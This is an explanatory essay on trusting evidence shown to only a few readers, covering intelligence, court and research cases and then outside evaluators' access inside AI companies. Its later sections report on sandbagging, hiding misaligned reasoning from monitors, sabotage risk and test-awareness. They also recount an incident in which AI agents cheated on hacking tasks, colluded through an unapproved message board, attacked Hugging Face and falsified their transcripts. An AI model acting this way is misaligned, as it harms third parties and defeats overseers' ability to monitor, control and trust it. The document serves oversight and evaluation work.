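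The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he couldn't explain the wall. He had claimed to be present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 technicians, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. In May the CIA formally declared his reports fabricated.

### Powell's briefing to the Security Council

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council and said that "solid sources" supported every statement he made (*U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, 2003). He described Curveball, without naming him, as an eyewitness whose account three other sources had backed up. He also showed drawings of the mobile factories. These were based on the sources' descriptions, so they made the claim more vivid but added no evidence.

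Powell and his staff had spent several days checking the draft with the CIA and taking out anything that looked doubtful. But he was being briefed himself, and nobody told him that one of his four sources was a known fabricator. A DIA official who knew about the fabricator attended two of the meetings, but said later that he hadn't realised the information came from that source.

Doubts about Curveball didn't reach Powell either. Several CIA officers said they had raised them with their superiors, but the agency's director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, denied hearing that Curveball might be a fabricator. The WMD Commission could not establish exactly what had happened, but found that the criticism became less pointed as it moved up the agency. This can happen whenever information passes through many people. If each of four people in a chain passes on a serious doubt 70%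 of the time, the doubt will reach the end only 24% of the time.

Powell would probably have made much the same speech about mobile factories whether or not they existed, because the CIA had assured him that they did. His evident care suggested that he was sincere, but it made it only slightly more likely that he was right.

Some of the briefing was easier to assess. Powell played recordings of intercepted conversations, so Arabic speakers could judge the words themselves. He also acknowledged that while most American experts thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, others thought they were for rockets. Reporting the majority view could still mislead, because the majority may not include the people who know most. The commission criticised the October estimate for counting agencies in this way when the Department of Energy, which had the most expertise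 in nuclear technology, did not think the tubes were for enrichment.

Powell gave a place and a date for some of his claims, such as the removal of chemical weapons from a depot at Taji just before inspectors arrived, so others could look for evidence about them. He gave no location for the mobile factories, and asked the council to imagine finding 18 trucks among the thousands on Iraq's roads. A single failed search would be only weak evidence against that claim.

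He also drew a conclusion from Iraq's silence, saying that it had once had chemical weapons and had not produced evidence that it had destroyed them. This is the reasoning behind unravelling, which assumes that a country with good news would have shown it. But Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 without UN supervision, and may have had little convincing evidence to show. As in Dye's analysis, silence is weak evidence when an innocent party might have nothing to disclose.

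Iraq's ambassador, Aldouri (2003), complained in a letter two weeks later that he had been given seven minutes to answer a 90-minute presentation. China, Russia and France called for the inspectors to have more time, according to RFE/RL. This was a sensible way to find out whether the claims were true, because inspectors could test some of them on the ground, while the council could test almost none from the briefing.

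### When a briefing can support a conclusion

A briefing is good evidence if the inspector would probably have heard something different had the claim been false. Several conditions make this more likely:

- The holder gives totals, such as the number of test runs, records or sources, and says how many of them go against the claim.
- It says which pieces of evidence have a common origin and which ones it has been unable to verify.
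- The inspector can check details with people the holder doesn't control, and she chooses the details after hearing the whole account.
- She can question the people who produced the evidence, including someone who doubts the conclusion.
- The holder would pay a real price for a false or misleading statement.

The outside checks matter most, because without them the totals and the list of weaknesses are just more statements by the holder. Suppose the inspector checks five details, each with a 95% chance of holding up if the account is true and a 50% chance if it is false. If the checks are independent and all five hold up, her odds that the account is true rise by a factor of about 25. She gets this result without opening any records, and it is stronger than the factor of 9.5 from the tests she chose herself in the earlier example.

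These checks work best for claims about particular events. They are much less useful for claims that something is absent, because they provide no information about tests the company never ran. If a briefing offers no way to check anything, the inspector can truthfully report what the company told her, but she shouldn't say she has confirmed it.

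## Relying on one trusted reader to report for everyone else

Sometimes a holder shows secret evidence to only one person or body, who then makes a public statement about it. The audience can't check the evidence, so it has to decide how much to trust this *trusted reader's* statement. That depends on who chose the reader, what they read, what they told the public, and whether anyone could contest it.

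### A Dutch prosecutor and the American missile data

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Three days later the US Secretary of State said that American systems had detected the launch and followed the missile's path to the aircraft. Dutch investigators asked for the data, but the Americans would not release it. Dutch prosecutors accepted that an enemy who learned how a missile-warning system worked could evade it. Instead of the data, the Dutch received a short memorandum from an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. It stated that the agencies had detected the launch of an SA-11, the NATO name for the Buk anti-aircraft missile, about six kilometres south of the town of Snizhne.

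Dutch law already allowed a designated prosecutor to read the secret sources behind a report from the Dutch intelligence services and check its accuracy (Wolffenbuttel 2021, *MH-17 Trial*). The Americans made an exception and gave him access to their own sources. According to the Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, several officials briefed him in the United States and let him read various documents, some of them classified, but not all of the underlying research and metadata. He reported that the sources he had consulted supported the memorandum.

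This check could have revealed that the memorandum misreported the American files. It was much less likely to reveal an error in the files themselves, such as a sensor reading that put the launch in the wrong place, because the prosecutor did not see all the data and the published account mentions no missile engineer helping him. He was independent of the Americans, but he worked for the organisation preparing the case against the suspects.

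Press reports made the check sound stronger than it was. NL Times' *Netherlands won’t protest Ukraine over missing MH17 radar pics* (2016) reported that the United States had confidentially shown the investigators its satellite images. The prosecutors later said that they had obtained no American images, and that the memorandum referred to detecting a missile, not to pictures of one. A satellite can detect a launch by its heat without photographing it. The official account therefore supports only the claim that one prosecutor heard a briefing and read documents about a detection. The confusion lasted until at least July 2020, when the District Court of The Hague (2020) was still seeking American "satellite footage" that people believed showed a launch.

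### What the Hague court relied on

Four men went on trial in the Netherlands in March 2020, accused of helping to bring the missile to the launch site. None attended, and only Oleg Pulatov sent lawyers. That June they asked to question the author of the American memorandum about what he had seen. The prosecutors told the court it would have to bear in mind that their colleague had not seen all the sources. The court had the investigating judge ask the Americans for their images again, since the last request dated from 2016. The Americans replied that the data were top secret and that they could add nothing to the memorandum.

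In June 2021 the Public Prosecution Service (2021) opposed questioning the memorandum's author, because his duty of secrecy would prevent him from answering. It also conceded that the memorandum had "limited probative value" and said it would not use the document as evidence. In an interim decision in November 2020, the court had already ruled that the defence must be able to verify incriminating evidence if there is reason to do so, but nobody could verify the memorandum.

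Wolffenbuttel, who had trained at the law firm defending Pulatov, had argued two months earlier that secret foreign intelligence should be used only to find evidence that both sides can test. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a rule of this kind. Its prosecutors could accept confidential information and use it to find new evidence, but they could not use the original information in court without disclosing it to the accused.

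In November 2022 the court convicted three of the men and acquitted Pulatov. It found that a Buk missile fired from a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi had hit the aircraft. The reasons the judges read out, which appear in the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), don't mention the American memorandum. They relied on evidence that the defence could examine:

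- People in two towns had photographed a smoke trail. The directions in the photographs crossed slightly west of Pervomaiskyi, and the Dutch meteorological institute checked the time of one series.
- A separatist fighter known as M58 described the launch.
- Intercepted calls and phone-mast data traced the launcher's route, and photographs and videos showed it on the way.
- Investigators found pieces of a Buk missile lodged in the wreckage, and a fragment of its warhead in a crew member's body.
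- Satellite pictures of the field from 16 July and from 20 and 21 July showed that one corner had turned dark and that tracks more than three metres wide had appeared.

The last item is a useful comparison with the American data because it also came from satellites. The investigators had obtained pictures for those dates from a commercial supplier, so other experts could study them, including any analyst Pulatov's lawyers could have hired. According to the Public Prosecution Service (2021), the European Space Agency compared these pictures with older ones of the field, found no earlier example of such uneven burning or ploughing, and concluded that something abnormal had happened there. An image analyst at the Dutch defence ministry separately judged the tracks too wide for a mowing machine.

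The field is south of Snizhne, so the American memorandum agreed with the court's finding. Anyone who accepted the Dutch prosecutor's word would not have been misled about the launch site. But this is only one case, and the court reached its conclusion without relying on the prosecutor's word.

The court did keep M58's identity from the public, but Pulatov's lawyers questioned the witness for several days, with some restrictions to protect him. They challenged inconsistencies in his account, and as a result the judges gave less weight to details such as times and distances. Hiding his name did less harm than the rule that stopped the American official from answering any questions.

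After the verdict, the Russian government complained that the case rested on anonymous testimony and that the United States had refused to let the judges view its images even under special conditions, according to Sputnik (2022), a Russian state news outlet. The first complaint leaves out the photographs and the missile parts. The second is stronger, because a supervised viewing would have given the judges something to assess. But Russia had supplied only low-resolution copies of the satellite pictures it had shown at a press conference, and it told the prosecutors in 2020 that it had not kept its images of the alternative launch site proposed by Pulatov's lawyers.

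The rival site came from calculations by Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk. The judges accepted that the company knew the weapon, but the Russian government had a stake in the outcome and the company was itself under sanctions over MH17. They would therefore give its findings weight only if others could follow and reproduce them. Dutch and Belgian experts could not, so the judges gave the findings no weight. An interested party can overcome distrust by showing its working, but a trusted reader of secret evidence can't, so her independence and competence matter a great deal.

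### Special advocates in British courts

In some British cases, a judge and a *special advocate* both see the secret evidence. The special advocate is a barrister with security clearance who reads the evidence critically and represents a person's interests at hearings that the person and his own lawyers may not attend. Britain created the role in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in Chahal v United Kingdom that a man facing deportation as a security risk had no effective way to challenge his detention in court. The role later spread to other cases, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 allowed closed hearings in ordinary civil claims that involve national security.

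The usual procedure is:

1. The Attorney General, who is the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate from a panel.
2. She can talk freely with the person and his lawyers until she receives the secret material.
3. After that she may not discuss the case with them unless the court permits it, and the government can object. They can still write to her, but she can't freely reply.
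4. At the closed hearing she argues that the government should disclose more, cross-examines its witnesses and disputes its conclusions.
5. The judge gives an open judgment, and a closed one for whatever must stay secret.

A special advocate can expose a contradiction between two intelligence reports, or point out that several reports have the same source. But she can't ask the person the reports are about, who is the one person likely to know whether a detail is wrong. Suppose a secret report places him at a meeting in Leeds on 3 March. He may have been in hospital that day, but asking him where he was would reveal what the report contains. She could ask him beforehand to list everywhere he had been for ten years, but he would remember little of it and would not know which day he needed to account for.

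In 2011, when the government was planning to extend closed hearings, 57 special advocates told it that the procedure was inherently unfair. They complained, among other things, that they had no practical way to call their own evidence. Their objection carries weight because they had read the secret material and seen how the hearings worked. It also shows that a special advocate's presence doesn't mean she endorses the result. She can lose the argument, and secrecy then prevents her from explaining in public why she thought the judge was wrong.

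### Telling the person the essence of the case

European courts have tried to reduce this problem by requiring the government to tell the person something about the case against them. In A and Others v United Kingdom (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that each man Britain had detained without trial as a suspected terrorist had to be told enough to give his special advocate effective instructions. The court's example was an allegation that someone had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He might answer it with an alibi or an innocent reason for being there, even if he never learned who had reported him.

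The judges found that some of the detainees had not had that chance. The government had accused two of them of raising money for terrorism. It disclosed evidence that large sums had moved through one man's bank account and that the other had raised money through fraud, but it kept secret the evidence connecting the money with terrorism. The men could explain where the money came from but couldn't challenge that connection. In two other cases, the allegations it disclosed were mostly general, such as membership of extremist groups.

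A summary can be usefully answered if an innocent person could reply to it in a way that a guilty one probably couldn't. Suppose a summary alleges that someone was at a training camp on particular dates, and that 60% of innocent people could produce good evidence against this, such as payslips from a job in another country, but only 5% of guilty people could. Producing such evidence would multiply the odds of innocence by 12, and failing to produce any would multiply the odds of guilt by about 2.4. But if the summary alleges only "links with extremists", innocent and guilty people alike can do little more than deny it, so the judge learns almost nothing from a denial.

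Britain's highest court applied the ruling a few months later, in Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF, to *control orders*, which restricted where terrorism suspects could go and whom they could meet. The Law Lords held that if the case against a suspect depended decisively on secret evidence, the suspect had to be given more than general assertions, however convincing the evidence looked. The government could still protect a source, but if it would not disclose enough, it had to give up the order, as it did in some cases.

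The European Union's Court of Justice adopted a similar rule in 2013 in the case of ZZ, a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain had refused to readmit. It held that he must in any event be told the essence of the grounds, though the evidence itself could remain secret. The requirement has limits. In Home Office v Tariq (2011), the UK Supreme Court did not require a summary for an immigration officer who claimed he had lost his security clearance because of discrimination. The judges thought he had less at stake than someone whose liberty the state had restricted.

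A summary of an AI company's secret tests, like an allegation, can be too vague for outsiders to dispute, as in "The model showed no dangerous ability." If the summary names the tests and states how many attempts and which tools the model had, another evaluator can object that the tests were too easy or that she got a different result.

### Certificates for research on confidential data

Economists often work with tax or medical records that the law forbids them to publish, so a journal's readers can't tell whether the author's code produces the numbers in the article. In 2019 Christophe Pérignon and colleagues described a solution in *Science*. Their French service, cascad, sends a reviewer into the secure computer system of CASD, a centre that gives approved researchers access to official data. The reviewer runs the author's code on the original data, compares the output with the article's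 tables and figures, and issues a certificate recording how well they match. The American Economic Association, which publishes several leading journals, also uses outside replicators when its own staff can't get the data.

Published results are worth checking even if everyone is honest. In 2015 the economists Andrew Chang and Phillip Li tried to reproduce the main results of 67 published papers. Without the authors' help, they succeeded with 22. When they calculated the success rate with the authors' help, they left out six papers because the data were confidential. A certification service can check papers like those.

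The certificate is reliable mainly because its claim is narrow. The reviewer has established that this code, run on these records, gives these numbers, but not that the records are accurate or that the author chose a sensible method. Because the official archive holds the data, the author can't quietly prepare a special version for the reviewer. Another researcher can also apply to the archive for access and repeat the check.

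### The Surgisphere database

A medical study that *The Lancet* published on 22 May 2020 had no such protection. It reported on about 96,000 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals and found that those who received the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. The World Health Organization suspended the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial within days.

The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors. *The Lancet*'s reviewers had assessed the manuscript without seeing the underlying records. Outside researchers soon found problems they could identify without the database. For example, the paper reported more Covid-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than Australia had recorded in total by then. Surgisphere replied that it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong group. More than a hundred scientists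 and doctors signed an open letter asking for an independent examination of the data.

The other three authors then appointed outside reviewers, with Desai's consent, to establish where the data came from, check whether the database was complete, and repeat the analysis. Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, its contracts with hospitals or an earlier audit report, saying this would break its agreements with clients. The reviewers told the authors that they could not do an independent review and withdrew. On 4 June, less than two weeks after publication, the three authors retracted the paper, citing Surgisphere's refusal. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study based on Surgisphere's data the same day.

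Hospital contracts often restrict what a company can share, so the refusal alone did not prove that the data were false. But the company could have proposed another way to check them, such as letting the reviewers search the database on the company's computers or asking a few hospitals to confirm that they had supplied records. Together, the refusal and the impossible Australian figures left no good reason to rely on the paper. The retraction did not mean that the drug worked, and a large British trial reported the next day that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths.

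*The Lancet* later began requiring that more than one author had directly accessed and verified the data. This would have been a considerable improvement for the Surgisphere paper, where three of the four authors depended on the fourth. But co-authors share an interest in publication, so a second author's check is weaker than an outsider's.

### When to rely on a reader's word

| | MH17 memorandum | Special advocate | Economics certificate | Surgisphere review |
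|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reader | Dutch law designated the official; the US agreed to admit him | The Attorney General | The certification service | Three of the authors, with the company's consent |
| What the reader saw | A briefing and some of the documents | The secret material given to the court | The code and the original data | Never the full data |
| What the public learned | That the sources he consulted supported the memorandum | An open judgment | How well the numbers matched | That the company had refused |
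| Who could contest it | No one in any effective way | The special advocate, and the person as far as his summary allowed | Other researchers with access to the archive | Outsiders, but only from the published figures |

The reader should be independent of both the holder and anyone who wants to use her conclusion. The choice of reader matters even if every candidate is honest. As in the earlier example, an endorsement from someone who wrongly endorses one false claim in ten multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about ten. But if the holder privately asks five such readers and publicises only one who agreed, a false claim has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting at least one endorsement, and the publicised endorsement multiplies the odds by only about 2.4. The audience therefore needs to know whether any other readers examined the evidence.

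The easiest safeguard is to announce the reader's name and the date her report is due before she begins. If she then withdraws, people will ask why, and she must be free to tell them. The public learned of Surgisphere's refusal because its reviewers could report it. If a contract had required the company's approval for any statement, the authors might have had to choose between withdrawing the paper without explanation and leaving it in place.

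The trusted reader's expertise has to match the claim. A lawyer can tell whether a memorandum matches the files behind it, but she may need an engineer to judge whether the files support the conclusion. Someone reviewing an AI company's hacking tests would need to know how to elicit a model's full ability. Otherwise, she could read every log without noticing that the model had lacked an obvious tool. For this reason, a small team is often better than one distinguished person, though each extra member makes a leak a little more likely.

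The trusted reader's public statement should state the limits of her review. She might write: "I read 40 of 600 test logs. I drew them at random from a list that the company gave me, and I could not check whether the list was complete. I asked for the logs from before March, and the company refused." None of this reveals what the logs contain. She can also say what finding would have changed her mind and whether the company removed anything important from her report, which some AI evaluators now disclose in a redaction summary statement. If she writes only that the evidence "supports the company's claim", her audience can't tell how careful she was.

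## What outside evaluators have been shown inside AI companies

Several AI companies have used the evaluation group METR as a trusted reader of their unpublished evidence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. It produced the other three, on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, without any company's involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free use of their models.

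METR can learn from a test score what a model did, but not how the company trained the model or uses it internally. Companies have therefore also given METR written answers, unpublished documents, access to internal models and, in the summer of 2026, the records of a serious incident.

### Written answers from OpenAI

OpenAI let METR test GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's *chain of thought*, the text in which a language model reasons before it answers or acts, for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. This check works only if training has not taught the model to keep such thoughts out of the text. METR couldn't observe the training, so it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the test scores and the monitoring were not misleading.

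METR left the exact wording of the checklist out of its public report. Lucas Sato, answering for METR in an online discussion, said that this and the other omissions had not affected its conclusions. METR was more open in November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model for programming. METR published a summary of what OpenAI had told it, including these statements:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.
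- It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It had told METR about any technique or internal tool known to improve the model's performance drastically.
- It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.
- It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

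METR said it had not verified these statements and assumed they were true. One line of the summary refers to GPT-5 instead of the new model, which suggests that OpenAI had answered mostly the same questions in August.

METR could partly test the statement about techniques by running the model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for programming agents, to see whether this made it more capable. METR measures ability by *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's software and less than an hour with Codex, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. METR had no similar way to test the statement about training pressure, because only OpenAI had the training records.

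The wording of the answers also matters. OpenAI could truthfully say that there was no "direct" pressure even if training had indirectly discouraged candid reasoning, and that it knew of no contrary evidence even if nobody had looked for any. Specific answers are still more useful than a general assurance, because an employee or a later document could contradict them. But like the letter a company's managers sign for its auditor, they are not enough by themselves.

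OpenAI has since combined written answers with more access. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it provided the model's raw chain of thought, a "railfree" version of the model, a guide to setting up Codex, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire (METR, 2026).

### Anthropic's report on sabotage

Anthropic has asked METR to review its written arguments that its models are safe. The first of these was a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that the company shared both the full and the redacted drafts. In February 2026 Anthropic shared a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the risk of *sabotage* was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as hiding flaws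 in computer code or corrupting the training data of its successors.

Anthropic gave METR the full text of its sabotage risk report, including five passages it removed from the public version, and a draft critique by one of its own teams. It also answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of the four main claims.

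METR's largest doubt concerned the tests of whether Opus 4.6 had harmful goals. Many of these tests used artificial situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR was therefore unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. It also said that it was more confident overall because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

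Anthropic's private answers changed METR's view in different directions:

- Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had looked over those, and it shared the results of further scans. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor.
- In one test, Opus 4.6 had been good at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that flaws in the experiment had probably made it look better at this than it was. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.
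- Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe because it closely resembled Opus 4.5. After learning privately how much the training had changed, METR concluded that the good behaviour of the older model was not strong evidence about the newer one.

The last two answers gave METR reasons to trust Anthropic's report less, which is some evidence that the company wasn't sharing only what helped its case. Anthropic revised the report in March, and METR then withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones. In a second review, METR (2026) reached the same overall judgment of the revised version.

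### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

METR was much more critical of another Anthropic document, the section on automated research in the February 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was therefore very low. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

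To review the automated R&D section of Anthropic's risk report, METR saw the questions from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, a summary of how Anthropic had followed up with some of them, an internal critique of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of how fast its research was speeding up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey. The main question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so Anthropic would have received the same answers whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 1%.

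The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help decide whether to rule out a higher level of risk, and the table with the main question covered abilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees still gave answers that implied a higher chance. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from the private documents that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

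METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without completely replacing researchers, for example if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but concluded that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed mainly because of its own test results and because the model had been in public use for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

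METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews, so someone who heard only its conclusions would not know that the evidence that persuaded it in the second was largely public. The private documents in that review mostly showed that Anthropic's survey was weaker than its report had suggested. Such public evidence would not exist for a model that nobody outside the company had used. METR's conclusion did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

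### One assessment at four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed four companies at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The subject was the AI agents that the companies used internally, including models they had not released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought.
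2. It also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its models were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which of their unpublished facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a single public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

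METR tested the models itself, so it relied less on the companies' word about what the agents could do than about how the companies monitored them. It also drew on a separate exercise in which an outside evaluator embedded at Anthropic tried to find weaknesses in Anthropic's defences.

Any company could have left the exercise without METR telling the public, so readers can't tell whether others took part and left. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so readers can't tell from its general conclusion whether one was much worse protected than the rest. METR planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and lists a second one for August to October of that year.

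### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice target using one specified flaw. ExploitGym's makers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them came to share a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

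OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, was under contract to it. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They and OpenAI settled on seven questions in advance:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended them for public release?
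2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resembled those METR had already published as a plan for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for preventing another attack.

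OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, from 26 June to 13 July. Hugging Face supported the end date by reporting that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. But OpenAI has said that agents were using unapproved message boards during training from May, and that they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation covered neither, so its findings are about the attack on Hugging Face and not everything the agents did that summer.

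The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not use the main model involved, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model on the same task, or change the instructions to see whether it would still join the attack.

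### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The visit was planned for two days on site but became three visits of about two days each, because the investigators kept telling OpenAI that their evidence was incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected by OpenAI, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then about 1.2 million | Nothing with confidence |
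| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same 1.2 million | More about the agents' reasoning, but the transcripts covered a minority of the activity |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 found by a simple search, making about 1,300 in all | The same 1.2 million | Answers to all seven questions, though preliminary ones |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Put together, they made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

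OpenAI had found the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the flaws the agents used. This was a reasonable way to find the attack quickly, but the search missed much of what led up to it. To measure the gap, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board during the second visit and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those among their transcripts.

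OpenAI repeated the check with a more thorough search and found six of the 15. It then tried a larger sample of roughly 300 messages about the attack and found the author for 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, it estimated the true share at about 30%. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate this gap, because it meant that its own selection had left out most of the activity.

After the first visit, the investigators proposed a broader set of records but were willing to publish without it if they could state the limits. OpenAI at first chose to have them publish without the broader set because assembling it would take too long. Once the extent of the gap was clear, OpenAI invited the investigators back and provided most of what they had asked for. The new set contained 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had selected every ExploitGym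 transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the text marking use of the main message board.

The simple rule was better than OpenAI's first selection because the investigators could work out which agents the rule would miss. For instance, it would leave out an agent that had never used the main board, but it would not leave out an agent just because nothing the agent did looked like an attack.

The additional transcripts also corrected mistakes. Wijk and colleagues had thought that one name that appeared all over the board referred to a phase of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work. They also learned then that agents had successfully falsified parts of some records. A report based on only the first two visits would have omitted the falsification, even if every statement in it had been true.

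### How the investigators checked the records

To check how complete the new set was, Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 random messages from the board and had AI agents search every transcript for the source of each one. The search found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages, the likely author but not the action for six, and nothing for one. (The rows of their table add up to 101, so one of them is probably off by one.) They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One miss in 100 gives a best estimate of 99%, with 95% confidence that the true share is above about 95%.

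The check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. The board partly substituted for the independent list that visiting evaluators usually lack. If OpenAI had withheld an agent's transcript, the agent's messages would still have been on the board. To hide the agent completely, the company would also have had to remove those messages and any replies that mentioned the agent.

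The board was an imperfect list because it also came from OpenAI. The company copied it on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation, and the investigators thought it unlikely but possible that agents had altered some messages by then. Agents had also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unapproved messages sent through the same internal system. The investigators' impression was consistent with this, but they did not examine the figure closely.

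The transcripts covered the complete set of agents, but most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had been reset. The investigators estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

The investigators also had to reconstruct the times of events. The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end, and OpenAI said it could not recover the time of every action in the days available. But agents sometimes saw the real time, for instance by checking the computer's date. The investigators used those moments as fixed points and estimated the times in between.

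They tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These results were probably too favourable, because the known times were often close together. The worst estimate, in a stretch with few known times, was wrong by about nine hours.

The investigators then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten occurred at moments when an agent had seen the time, and the estimates for these were correct to within a few seconds. The rest fell between such moments, and their estimates were correct to within a few minutes. The second group is the real test of the estimates, but it is small. Even if one estimate in four were badly wrong, ten random ones would all be right about 6% of the time. The method is therefore accurate enough to show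 which day the attack began, but not always which of two agents acted first.

The investigators relied on OpenAI's word for some points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. It also attested that it had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and that the investigators were not missing any critical step between 26 June and that date, a period from which they had seen only one transcript.

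Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out further cases. OpenAI's attestation doesn't address this, because a company can honestly say that it removed nothing from a transcript that an agent had already falsified.

### Findings that depended on AI analysis

Many of the transcripts were millions of *tokens* long, tokens being the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 300 words a minute would need more than 100 hours to read three million tokens, or roughly two million words. The investigators had over a thousand transcripts and six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for this and raised the investigators' usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

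The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only some of it by hand, but they caught several serious errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described an attacker's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code without saying clearly that the request was deceptive.

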